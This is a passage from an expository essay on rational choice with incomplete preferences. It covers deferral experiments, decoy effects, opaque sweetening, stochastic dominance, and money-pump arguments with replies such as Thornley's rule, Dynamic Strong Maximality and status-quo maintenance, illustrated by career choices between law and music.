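The optional group did better on every measure, although none of these differences was significant at the 5% level in either experiment alone. Part of the advantage arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to be inconsistent. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the share of simulated random choosers who would have passed the same test. This left 57.0% for the forced group and 60.9% for the optional group, reducing the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a third experiment, which used lotteries, the groups did not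 differ significantly overall.

The evidence is stronger for indecisive people. Participants completed a questionnaire about how easily they make decisions. Under forced choice, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the least decisive third. Under optional choice, the figures were 72% and 78%, which did not differ significantly. Practice may also have mattered. When the researchers ignored each person's first five decisions, the original 14-point gap shrank to 8 points.

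In the optional group, 54 people deferred at least once, and on average they deferred at nearly half of the menus. Gerasimou's model fitted the decisions of 81% of them better than a complete ranking, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly. One participant chose headset v over w and y, and z over w and y, but deferred whenever v and z were both available. A complete ranking always predicts a choice, so it mispredicts every deferral, which gives Gerasimou's model a large advantage among people who often defer. In the optional group as a whole, a complete ranking was the better explanation for 71% of people.

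Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot prove that preferences are incomplete. They also could not properly test models in which people take any maximal option, because they recorded only one choice from each menu. Their experiment still suggests that forcing indecisive people to answer creates some of the inconsistency that researchers find.

### When a worse option changes the choice

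Someone who picks among maximal options may be influenced by an option they would never take. Suppose a recruiter offers Better-paid law and Music, then adds Law at the original salary. Law is worse than Better-paid law but not worse than Music, and adding it may draw people towards Better-paid law. Huber, Payne and Puto first reported this "attraction effect" in 1982, and van Hees and colleagues note that many experiments have studied it since. The added option is often called a decoy.

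*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) explains the effect by partial dominance. In this model, a person chooses an option only if nothing on the menu beats it and it beats at least one other option. If no option meets both conditions, the person defers. The table compares this model with maximality and with the model that Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested, in which people choose only a best option.

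| Careers on offer | Maximal careers | Choice by partial dominance | Choice if only a best option will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law, Music | Both | Defer | Defer |
| The same two and Law | Better-paid law, Music | Better-paid law | Defer |
| The same two and Part-time music | Better-paid law, Music | Music | Defer |
| All four | Better-paid law, Music | Either of these | Defer |

An option may be easier to justify, to oneself or to others, when it beats another option. The model also explains why the effect appears to be stronger when people can defer. If they must choose between Better-paid law and Music, some will take Better-paid law even without a decoy. If they can defer, the model predicts that nobody will take it until Law is added, so adding Law can increase Better-paid law's share by more. The model also predicts that people who already have one of the options will give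 it up only for something they prefer. This habit can protect them from losses in a series of trades.

Gerasimou points out that partial dominance cannot explain why some people defer more often when a menu is longer. The headset experiment found no clear sign of that behaviour on menus of up to five items. But it did not include obvious decoys, so it also provides little evidence about partial dominance.

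Under Sen's rule, Better-paid law and Music are both permissible with or without the decoy, Law. Law gives the chooser no new information about how the other two compare, yet whoever draws up the menu can influence the result by including it. A fixed score prevents this because the two careers keep the same scores whatever else is available, although the weight used to calculate those scores may be arbitrary.

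The chooser can get some of the same protection without a score by removing the decoys, Law and Part-time music, before comparing the remaining careers. If one decoy has already had an effect, the chooser can repeat the comparison with the other. Someone who chooses Better-paid law when Law is an option, but Music when Part-time music is an option, is responding to the decoys and has not formed a preference between the two careers.

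## Choosing when the outcomes are uncertain

So far the chooser has known which career each option leads to. When the chooser doesn't know this, incomparability creates a new problem. One option can offer better overall chances even though the chooser would not prefer its outcome to the alternative's, no matter how things turn out.

The standard example, known as "opaque sweetening", comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010). Hare has no preference between two items, A and B, and still has none if either comes with an extra dollar. A coin toss decides which item goes into which of two opaque boxes. Hare then sees someone add a dollar to one of the boxes, and may take either one.

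Suppose the boxes hold contracts for Law and Music, and a raise of half a point of pay takes the place of the dollar. The raise turns Music into Better-paid music, rated 4.5 for pay and 8 for fulfilment.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First box | Better-paid law | Better-paid music |
| Second box | Music | Law |

If the coin landed heads, the chooser has no preference between the boxes, because one contains Better-paid law and the other contains Music, which are incomparable. If it landed tails, the choice is between Better-paid music and Law. These are also incomparable, because Better-paid music scores higher when pay has a weight of 0.4 (6.6 to 5.0) and lower when pay has a weight of 0.7 (5.55 to 6.5). Yet both boxes give an even chance of law or music, and only the first includes a raise.

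### Two principles that conflict

One way to compare the boxes is by their chances alone. According to stochastic dominance, a chooser must prefer gamble A to gamble B if A gives at least as high a chance of reaching or beating each possible outcome, and a higher chance for at least one of them. Each box gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as Law and a 50% chance of something at least as good as Music. But only the first box gives any chance of something at least as good as Better-paid law, so the chooser must prefer that box.

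The other way is to compare the boxes for each result of the toss. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, calls the relevant rule the Never Worse Principle. If one option's outcome is not worse than another's in any state of the world, rationality does not require the chooser to prefer the other. The second box is never worse than the first, so the chooser need not prefer the first. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a similar principle about which options a person may choose. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject it and side with stochastic dominance.

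The two principles cannot conflict when preferences are complete, because an outcome that is not worse than another is then at least as good. An option whose outcome is never worse therefore also offers chances that are at least as good.

Incomplete preferences also need a more careful definition of stochastic dominance. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, credit the philosopher Jeffrey Russell with showing that the usual definition, given above, goes wrong when some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of unemployment (rated 0 on both attributes) or a dream job (rated 8 on both), and another gives an even chance of Law or Music. Both gambles give a 50% chance of something at least as good as Law and a 50% chance of something at least as good as Music. Only the first offers the dream job, so the usual definition requires the chooser to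 prefer it, although at a weight of 0.5 it averages 4 and the second averages 5.75.

A safer test is whether we can pair equal chances in the two gambles so that the first gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Hare's boxes pass this test because we can pair Better-paid law with Law and Better-paid music with Music.

### Average scores under every completion

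Hare leans towards a rule called prospectism. It permits an option if and only if the option has the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average weighted by probability, under at least one completion of the chooser's preferences. Let u be the utility function for any completion. The first box's expected utility exceeds the second's by:

½ [u(Better-paid law) − u(Law)] + ½ [u(Better-paid music) − u(Music)]

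Every completion keeps the preference for the raise, so both brackets are positive. It makes no difference how the completion ranks law against music, because both boxes give the same chance of each. The chooser's permissible weights show the same result:

| Weight on pay | Average for the first box | Average for the second box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.90 | 5.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| 0.7 | 6.20 | 5.85 |

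Prospectism therefore forbids taking the second box, as do other rules that use a set of utility functions in this way, including Levi's.

### Replies from those who permit either box

Hare argues that the dollar is a reason to take the first box, and that nothing the chooser knows favours the second. Bales and colleagues reply with a case about someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, adds a suit to both boxes.

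| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit and $1 | Casual voucher and $1 |
| Left-hand box | Casual voucher and suit | Suit-shop voucher |

The person would much rather have the casual voucher with a suit than any other outcome, so they should take the left-hand box. But both boxes give the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box contains the dollar, so counting reasons separately would lead them to choose the right-hand box. This is the wrong answer because a suit is worth more to someone who also has casual clothes. The case is a good objection to Hare's argument from reasons, but not to stochastic dominance, because the right-hand box has no chance of anything as good as the casual voucher with a suit and so does not dominate the left-hand box.

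Hare also compares the case with a single opaque box that holds A or B, which the chooser may take with or without a dollar. Here everyone should take the dollar, and the chances of getting A or B are the same as with two boxes. Bales and colleagues reply that with one box, adding the dollar gives a preferred outcome however the coin landed, whereas with two boxes it never does.

They add that if a die decides what is inside, the dollar is still worth taking from a single box, but that prospectism may no longer require the sweetened one of two boxes. Suppose the sweetened box has a 1 in 6 chance of holding the law contract and a 5 in 6 chance of holding the music contract, and the other box holds the remaining contract. At a weight of 0.7 the sweetened box averages 5.77 and the other 6.28, so prospectism permits either. Bales and colleagues say that prospectism requires the sweetened box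 only when the chances are exactly even. That is true if law could be better or worse than music by any amount. But if the weights range only from 0.4 to 0.7, the sweetened box averages higher at every weight as long as its chance of holding the law contract is between about 37% and 57%.

A third argument for permitting either box is that someone who could see inside both would have no preference, so the chooser need not have one either. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we cannot always adopt the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose one gamble adds a raise to Law if a coin lands heads, and another adds it if the coin lands tails. Someone who knew how the coin landed would prefer one gamble, but someone who doesn't know how it landed should be indifferent between them.

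The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield objects that requiring the chooser to take the first box goes beyond what they care about, since it will not bring an outcome they prefer. Francis and Gustafsson answer that people care about outcomes because of features such as pay and fulfilment. In our example, both boxes average 5.5 for fulfilment, but the first averages 6.5 for pay and the second only 6. Their answer is persuasive when the features contribute separately to the value of a career, but less so when they interact, as the suit and the casual clothes do.

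### Why the Never Worse Principle leads to intransitive preferences

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), Doody argues that any plausible theory that allows incomplete preferences and satisfies the Never Worse Principle violates transitivity. We can show this by adding small payments to one of Doody's examples. Three tickets pay out on the same coin toss, and the ticket holder has no preference between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, even if one of them comes with an extra $20. Having one holiday does not change how much they value the other.

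| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | Ski holiday and $20 | Beach holiday and $20 |
| Ticket 2 | Both holidays and $10 | $10 |
| Ticket 3 | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

1. Ticket 2 gives an extra beach holiday on heads, and Ticket 1 gives one on tails. These advantages cancel out, but Ticket 1 pays $10 more either way, so the holder prefers Ticket 1 to Ticket 2.
2. Ticket 2 gives an extra ski holiday on heads, and Ticket 3 gives one on tails. These cancel out too, but Ticket 2 pays $10 more, so the holder prefers Ticket 2 to Ticket 3.
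3. Tickets 1 and 3 give different holidays on heads and on tails, so the Never Worse Principle permits the holder to have no preference between them.

Someone who uses this permission prefers Ticket 1 to Ticket 2 and Ticket 2 to Ticket 3, but does not prefer Ticket 1 to Ticket 3, so their strict preferences are intransitive. These preferences do not form a cycle, so a score could still represent both of them, but it would have to rank Ticket 1 above Ticket 3. Doody thinks the money pump for intransitive preferences is more serious than the one for incomplete preferences.

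A stronger principle requires a chooser to prefer an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues find a version of it attractive, but Francis and Gustafsson show that it produces a cycle in cases like that of Ash, Birch and Cedar, the three agencies that assign careers by the colour of a ball.

Ash offers a better career than Birch for one colour and an incomparable one for the other two, so the stronger principle requires preferring Ash to Birch. For the same reason, it requires preferring Birch to Cedar and Cedar to Ash. The three agencies offer the same overall chances, one-third for each career.

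### The case for stochastic dominance

In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader argues for using stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. Comparing options state by state fails when the choice affects how likely each state is. Bales and colleagues describe someone who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that they will either die or survive, and would rather not sit in a shelter in either case. Bader suggests that comparing outcomes within a state works only because those outcomes are equally likely. If so, we may also compare equally likely outcomes from different states. Francis and Gustafsson point out that an example Bader meant to show a cycle does not produce one, and they correct the example with three gambles of their own.

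They also offer a new argument that does not assume the chooser can compare law with music. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, white or blue.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | Music | Unemployment |
| 2 | Unemployment | Music | Law |
| 3 | Music | Unemployment | Law |
| 4 | Music | Law | Unemployment |

Each gamble after the first swaps two equally likely outcomes of the one before, and one of the two is always unemployment, which is worse than either career on both attributes. Swapping the colours for the career and unemployment should not matter, so the chooser is indifferent between Gambles 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. By transitivity, they are indifferent between 1 and 4. Blue leads to unemployment in both of these, so we can ignore it. The chooser must therefore be indifferent between red leading to Law and white to Music, and the reverse.

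The same applies to heads and tails. The second box is then as good as it would be with its contents swapped, and the first box is better than that swapped version whether the coin lands heads or tails. By transitivity, the chooser must prefer the first box to the second. A defender of the Never Worse Principle could reply that Gambles 1 and 4 are unranked, but would have to deny that indifference is transitive, reject the step that ignores blue, or give up ordinary reasoning about chances even for careers and unemployment.

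In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice. By itself it seems too weak, since it does not rank a sure $100 against an even chance of $300. Tarsney shows that the option with the higher average payoff can dominate if the chooser is uncertain enough about other things that affect the total, such as the value of the rest of the world. This result assumes payoffs are numbers that can be added, so it does not directly apply to Law and Music.

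### A gamble that is never worse and probably better

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody accepts that the main arguments for the Never Worse Principle fail, but defends a weaker principle against prospectism. This weaker principle permits choosing an option that is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better than each.

Suppose the boxes hold the two holidays, and the first also contains $20. The chooser can buy the first box for $2.50 or roll a die for free, getting the second box on a 1 and the first on any other number. On a 1, rolling gives a different holiday from buying, and the chooser prefers neither outcome. Otherwise, rolling gives the same box and saves $2.50. Rolling is therefore never worse, and better five times in six.

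Prospectism nevertheless requires buying, at least for someone who is neutral about small risks. Both options give an even chance of each holiday, but buying leaves $17.50 for certain while rolling brings $16.67 on average. Stochastic dominance alone doesn't settle the choice, because only rolling can bring the full $20. But Doody derives a preference for buying from transitivity and assumptions like those about the three tickets. Anyone who accepts these has to explain why rolling would be irrational. Doody thinks the most promising responses are to deny that rolling is permissible or to give up transitivity.

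### Negative Dominance and Independence

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) introduces Negative Dominance, a principle that does not refer to states. It allows someone to prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. It permits a preference for Hare's first box because that box might hold Better-paid law, the other might hold Law, and the chooser prefers Better-paid law to Law. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance.

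It conflicts instead with Independence, the condition about mixing lotteries that Aumann's theorem assumes. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), also by Lederman, describes Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and each extra matchstick as much as the last, and she is neutral about risk. If a coin lands heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles; if it lands tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She prefers neither result to keeping what she has, although on average she gains one of each.

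Lederman first thought it obvious that Mira should ignore this average, because she will never receive it. But two weaker premises also imply that she should prefer the game. The first is Independence, and the second is that Mira values a gamble at its average when only the number of marbles or only the number of matchsticks is uncertain. The table shows the argument, with matchsticks first and marbles second.

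| Four-sided die | Original game | Improved game | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4, 0 | +4, 0 | +4, −2 |
| 2 | −4, 0 | −4, +4 | −2, +4 |
| 3 | 0, +4 | 0, +4 | −2, +4 |
| 4 | 0, −4 | +4, −4 | +4, −2 |

In the original game the gains and losses of each item balance, so the premises imply that Mira is indifferent between playing and keeping what she has. The improved game adds four marbles to one result and four matchsticks to another, so she prefers it. Results 1 and 4 now both bring four matchsticks, so she can replace their marbles with the average, a loss of two. Results 2 and 3 both bring four marbles, and their matchsticks average a loss of two. These replacements produce the coin-toss game, so she must prefer that game to keeping what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

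Lederman's paper on Independence keeps incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance, rejects Independence, and proves that such a theory is consistent. The career chooser who averages scores at every permissible weight keeps Independence and violates Negative Dominance. For example, they prefer a coin toss between Better-paid law and Music over Teaching, but prefer neither career to Teaching.

Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. In their example, an employee can accept $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or take a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the employee may reasonably prefer the certain offer even if they do not prefer it to either package in the gamble. Lederman's point still applies, since the employee will get one package, not the average. The average is a better guide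 for someone who will face many similar gambles, because their average result is likely to be close to it.

### The dominance argument against incompleteness

Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue that no two outcomes are incomparable. Their argument is about which outcomes are better, not which ones people prefer. In their example, a coin toss decides the careers of two people who could become artists or bankers.

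| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | One artist and one banker | The same, with the careers swapped |
| Lottery 2 | Two slightly better-off artists | Two bankers |

The argument has four premises:

1. The lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, and remain so after a slight improvement to one of them.
2. Incomparability between lives carries over to groups, so one artist and one banker are incomparable with two bankers or with two slightly better-off artists.
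3. By Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's.
4. By a principle called Personal Good, a lottery is better overall if it gives someone better chances and nobody worse ones, provided that each person is equally likely to exist under both lotteries.

The first three premises imply that Lottery 2 is not better. But Lottery 2 gives each person the same chance of each career as Lottery 1, with a small improvement if they become an artist, so Personal Good implies that it is better. Tarsney and colleagues resolve the contradiction by rejecting incomparability.

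They think defenders of incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance instead. Rejecting it suits those who regard "better" as indeterminate between several complete rankings. If each ranking adds up the values of the two lives and averages over the coin toss, Lottery 2 is better on every ranking by the value of the improvement.

Those who think Hare's second box is no worse because the first box's contents are not better in either possible state cannot easily reject Negative Dominance, since their state-by-state principle implies it. If no outcome of one lottery is better than any outcome of another, then none is better in the same state. They would have to reject another premise, such as Personal Good, which some egalitarians already question.

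### What a chooser can safely do

The first of Hare's boxes is a safe choice on every view, because those who defend the second say only that it is also permissible. The other cases are similar:

| Choice | Highest average under every completion | Never Worse Principle | Stochastic dominance with Negative Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare's first or second box | First box | Either | First box |
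| Teaching, or a coin toss between Better-paid law and Music | Coin toss | Either | Either |
| Buying the first box, or rolling the die | Buying | Rolling is permissible | No verdict |

None of these principles forbids taking the option with the highest average under every completion. Only the stronger state-by-state principle forbids it, by requiring the roll of the die, and that principle leads to a cycle. Scoring the options on a single scale would lead to the same choice under any permissible weight, so using one exact weight does not make the choice arbitrary in these cases.

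The weight does matter when the averages disagree, as they did when the first box had a 1 in 6 chance of holding the law contract. Prospectism then permits either box, while a chooser who uses a single score must take one of them because of a weight they have no reason to favour.

*Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) proposes settling such disagreements by a vote among the completions. Better-paid law comes first in two of the three possible rankings of Better-paid law, Law and Music, so it wins. But if Part-time music replaces Law on the list, Music comes first in two of the three rankings and wins instead. The choice between Better-paid law and Music therefore depends on which decoy, Law or Part-time music, is on the list.

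## Making a series of choices without ending up worse off

Someone who makes several choices in a row can follow their preferences every time and still finish with less than they could have had. Gustafsson uses such cases, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences contain no cycles and leave no pair of options unranked. If the argument works, someone who cannot rank law against music has a practical reason to put both careers on a single scale, even if the scale is arbitrary.

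### Cycles and foresight

The academic with three contracts prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean took $60 because the academic judged each swap as if no others would follow. Gustafsson finds this version unconvincing, because even a rational person can lose money to someone who knows more about what is coming.

Suppose the academic knows that the dean will offer the assistant professorship, then the associate one, then the full one again, and will charge $20 for the last swap only. The academic can reason backwards. They would pay for the last swap, so accepting the associate professorship would mean ending up with the full professorship and $20 less. They prefer the assistant professorship to that, so they make the first swap, refuse the second and pay nothing.

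Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" defeats this kind of foresight by putting the costly offer first:

| Offer | If the academic accepts | If the academic refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship, less $20 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Associate professorship | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Assistant professorship | Full professorship, for free |

The academic would accept the third offer, because they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing the second offer would leave them with the assistant professorship, so they would accept the associate one. Refusing the first offer would then leave them with the associate professorship, and they prefer the full one even at a cost of $20. So they accept the first offer and pay $20 for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson can raise the loss above $1,000,000 by adding more offers, as long as small changes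 in money do not alter the academic's preferences.

In another version, the dean repeats any offer that the academic refuses. This version works only if the academic expects to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally, which is a strong assumption. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption because the academic accepts the first offer, which ends the series.

One objection is that the academic cannot secure the free contract, because they cannot make their later self refuse the other two. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given the academic's preferences, but he blames the preferences themselves, because only their cycle prevents the later refusals. Another objection is that the academic may dislike "the full professorship less $20, when I could have had it for free" more than the same contract in other circumstances. Gustafsson answers that if people could always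 redescribe outcomes like this, no series of choices would count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other.

### A loss that preferences permit but do not force

Incomparability can lead to a loss even though it does not create a cycle. Suppose the chooser holds a law contract. A recruiter lets them keep it for free or trade it for a choice between music and the same law contract with a $100 fee. The fee is much too small to make the chooser rank law against music.

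The chooser does not prefer Law to Music, so their preferences seem to allow them to give up the contract. They also have no preference between Music and Law with the fee, so they may then pick the law contract and pay $100 for something they could have kept for free. But they may just as well pick Music, in which case the recruiter has only exchanged one contract for another. Gustafsson calls this a "non-forcing" money pump and considers it a poor way to exploit anyone.

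The loss occurs when a chooser switches between permissible weights. Music scores higher than Law at a weight of 0.4 on pay, but Law scores higher at 0.7, even after the fee. A chooser who uses the lower weight for one choice and the higher weight for the next will pay the fee, although no single weight justifies both choices. Keeping to any one weight avoids the loss. Rules that let the chooser switch between completions are open to the same kind of loss. Kaivanto designed the vote among completions partly to withstand a "weak money pump" that Martin Peterson had used against prospectism.

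Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that the two choices may be irrational together even though neither is irrational alone. Gustafsson objects that the chooser would then have no guidance on when to stop. He thinks the mistake must be giving up the free contract, because the chooser prefers it to what they end up with. When they later pick Law with the fee, they turn down only Music, which they do not prefer to Law with the fee.

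Gustafsson concludes that the chooser should keep Law from the start, even if they would have gone on to pick Music. He generalises this into a precautionary rule that a chooser should refuse a step if one of its possible results is worse than a possible result of the alternative, unless the alternative also has a possible result that is worse than one of the step's. A result counts as possible if the chooser could reach it without making an irrational choice later.

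The rule protects the chooser from this recruiter, but not from one who makes both paths risky. Suppose one path leads to a choice between Music for free and Law with a fee, and the other to a choice between Law for free and Music with a fee. Whichever path the chooser takes, they may end up paying for a career that the other path offered for free. Still, each path includes a free career, so they never have to pay.

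### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's "Precaution Money Pump" is meant to force the loss by exploiting the chooser's caution. The chooser again starts with a free contract for Law and knows all the offers in advance:

| Offer | If the chooser accepts | If the chooser refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a $100 fee | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Law with a $200 fee | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Music | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Music with a $100 fee | Law, for free |

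The chooser ranks each career above the same career with a fee, but cannot rank any version of law against any version of music. They work backwards:

1. At offer 4, they might accept or refuse, because they have no preference between Law and Music with a fee.
2. At offer 3, refusing might leave them with Music with a fee, which is worse than Music, and could not bring anything they prefer to Music. By the precautionary rule, they accept Music.
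3. At offer 2, they are in effect choosing between Law with a $200 fee and Music. They might take either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave them with Law and a $200 fee, which is worse than Law with a $100 fee. It could otherwise lead only to Music, which they do not prefer. By the precautionary rule, they accept and pay $100.

The chooser could have kept Law for free by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson can also make this money pump ruinous by repeating it with gradually smaller payments and letting the chooser pay a large sum at the start to avoid the whole series.

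The argument depends mainly on these assumptions:

- If small fees on one career leave law and music unranked, so do small fees on the other.
- Only the options still available should matter to a choice.
- The chooser reasons backwards, and expects to choose rationally at every offer they can reach without a mistake.
- Anyone who knows the offers in advance and pays for what they could have kept for free has been irrational.
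- If someone's beliefs and preferences are rational but their series of choices is not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is irrational does not depend on what the person actually does later.

Gustafsson uses the last three, together with the assumption about available options, to justify the precautionary rule. He blames the loss on the chooser's incomplete preferences, since the chooser reasons correctly at every offer.

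Someone with less foresight, who considered only the two contracts in front of them, would do better at the first offer because they would refuse to pay $100 for the one they already had. The pump works because the chooser expects to make a bad choice later and pays to avoid it. Several replies therefore try to show that the later choice would not be bad.

### Remembering what was turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. In the single-fee case, someone who turned down the free law contract is not allowed to pay for it later, so they take Music.

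The rule also changes the result of the Precaution Money Pump. It forbids someone who has refused Music at offer 3 from accepting Music with a fee at offer 4, so they would keep Law. It also forbids someone who has refused Law with a $100 fee from accepting it with a $200 fee. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to Law or Music, both without a fee. Law without a fee is better than Law with a fee, and Music is not worse than Law with a fee, so under the precautionary rule the chooser should now refuse the first offer.

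Resolute choice has a similar effect. A resolute chooser picks a plan at the start and carries it out even if they later prefer something else. The academic could use it to escape the Upfront Money Pump, but would have to refuse the assistant professorship at the last offer despite preferring it. Thornley points out that someone with incomplete but transitive preferences never has to act against a preference in this way. Their plan only decides between options that they cannot rank.

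Gustafsson objects to Thornley's rule on the grounds that past offers are sunk costs. Suppose two people must each choose between Music and Law with a fee. One of them gave up a free law contract earlier, and the other never had one. Thornley's rule forbids only the first person from paying for Law. Gustafsson sees no reason for them to choose differently, since neither can get Law for free now.

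People usually criticise attention to sunk costs because it leads someone to continue a project they would be better off stopping. Thornley's rule does not have this problem, since the chooser does not prefer the contract it forbids to the one it leaves available. Gustafsson is right that the lost contract does not make Music a better career, but the chooser has to decide somehow, and considering past offers prevents a loss that a coin toss would not. *Choices without preferences: Principles of rational arbitrariness*, published in 2025, also lists the sunk cost effect among the apparent anomalies that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences helps to explain.

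A chooser who is certain to follow Thornley's rule might also say that they need no precaution. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the chooser expects to do. This reply succeeds only if breaking the rule later would not itself be irrational, so the disagreement again depends on whether a chooser may take past offers into account.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

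Thornley's rule concerns only past offers, so by itself it does not prevent missed gains. Suppose someone with a contract for Law can swap it for Music, and then swap Music for Better-paid law. Refusing the first swap does not break the rule, but it leaves them with Law when two swaps would have got them Better-paid law. To avoid this, they have to compare whole plans.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule that does both, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It adapts Richard Bradley's strong maximality, which excludes any option that another beats and any option that ties with an excluded one. At each point, the chooser applies this test to the plans still available. They may follow any plan that passes, unless another passing plan beat it earlier in the series.

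In the Precaution Money Pump, the available plans lead to five possible results, and only free Law and free Music pass the test. The chooser therefore refuses the first two offers, then accepts or refuses Music. If they refuse it, the last offer is a choice between Law and Music with a fee. Neither beats the other, but the chooser keeps Law because free Music, which was available earlier, beats Music with a fee.

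Petersen distinguishes preferences that force a loss from those that only allow one. His results assume that preferences stay the same throughout and meet Suzumura's condition on circular chains.

| How the person chooses | What they know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One offer at a time, by strong maximality | What every choice leads to | Preferences never force a loss but may permit one |
| By looking ahead and reconsidering at each step, using Dynamic Strong Maximality | What every choice leads to | They never finish with something worse than another plan offered |
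| The same | Only the probabilities, which do not depend on what they plan to do later | They never follow a plan that was worse than another at the start |
| By reasoning backwards, using Dynamic Strong Maximality | Only the probabilities, which may depend on their later plans | The same |
| By committing to a plan at the start | Either | The same, because they never abandon the plan |

Probabilities can depend on later plans if, for example, someone predicts what the chooser will do and acts on the prediction. Petersen also shows that reasoning backwards with plain strong maximality is not enough to prevent permitted losses. The chooser must also remember earlier plans.

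The guarantees cover only choices that the chooser knows about. Someone might take Law without knowing that the other path led to a choice between Music and Better-paid law. They would regret it afterwards, but someone with complete preferences who regarded Law and Music as equal could end up with the same regret. A single score does not help a person take account of offers they have never considered.

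These rules all reject the same assumption in Gustafsson's argument, but other replies reject different ones:

| Reply | Assumption rejected |
|---|---|
| Thornley's rule, resolute choice and Dynamic Strong Maximality | Only the options still available should matter |
| Rabinowicz's suggestion that two acceptable choices can be irrational together | An irrational series must contain an irrational choice |
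| Bader's view that giving up free Law is a mistake only if the chooser then pays for it | What a person does later cannot make an earlier choice irrational |

Gustafsson once held a view similar to Bader's, but now finds it implausible that a choice could become irrational because of something that happens afterwards. Rabinowicz's and Bader's replies block the argument for precaution, but a chooser at the last offer cannot use them to decide which contract to take. The rules that use past offers do settle that choice, so they are more useful to someone who wants to avoid a loss as well as an accusation of irrationality.

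### Keeping the status quo

The economist Michael Mandler (2005) defends an even simpler policy of keeping what you have unless someone offers you something clearly better. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, he uses it to separate the preferences a person holds from those their choices seem to reveal. A person who follows this policy never ends up worse off, even though their choices can be intransitive.

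If the career chooser follows this policy, they keep Law when offered Music, keep Music when offered Better-paid law, and swap Law for Better-paid law. These choices look like a cycle to an observer, but nobody can use them as a money pump. The chooser swaps only for something they prefer, so if their underlying preferences are transitive, they always end up with the original contract or a better one.

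The policy works against all the recruiters described above. The chooser keeps Law in the single-fee case and refuses every offer in the Precaution Money Pump. Like Thornley's rule, the policy conflicts with the assumption that only the available options matter, because it treats the contract the chooser already has differently from the others.

It also predicts some behaviour that economists often regard as irrational. The career chooser would give up a point of fulfilment only for at least 1.5 points of pay, the minimum at a weight of 0.4. They would give up at most 0.43 points of pay to gain a point of fulfilment, the maximum at a weight of 0.7. They therefore demand much more pay to lose a point of fulfilment than they would give up to gain one. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) argues that this gap is a consequence of rationality, as well as loss aversion and people's attachment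 to what they own.

Behavioural economists usually explain such attachment by letting preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as several, so nobody can judge whether a decision made that person better or worse off. With stable but incomplete preferences, we can still make that judgment whenever the person ranks the two outcomes. *Marginal Utility Matters*, the opening chapter of Mandler's 2025 book, adds that economists should not expect status quo bias to fade when people have more time to think. That seems right for people who have no rate of exchange to discover, but less so for those who have not thought about it yet.

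The policy protects people from losing what they have, but not from missing out on gains. Someone who refuses to swap Law for Music will never get the later offer of Better-paid law. The policy also doesn't help a graduate with two job offers and no current job. And it fails if preferences are cyclic, as with the academic, who regards each of the dean's swaps as a clear improvement.

Finally, keeping the status quo makes the result depend on where a person starts. If two people have identical preferences but one starts in law and the other in music, each will stay in their first career. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, points out that people who choose arbitrarily between options they cannot rank risk missing goals they can identify, such as greater wealth. Keeping the status quo removes that risk, but the choice between law and music remains as arbitrary as the starting point.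 An employer or government that sets the default also decides which career people end up with.

### Two friends and a pizza

Missed gains are the basis of an argument that people with incomplete preferences would want to complete them. John Wentworth once held that someone who refuses to swap between unranked pizzas need not be making any mistake. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue the opposite with an example about themselves:

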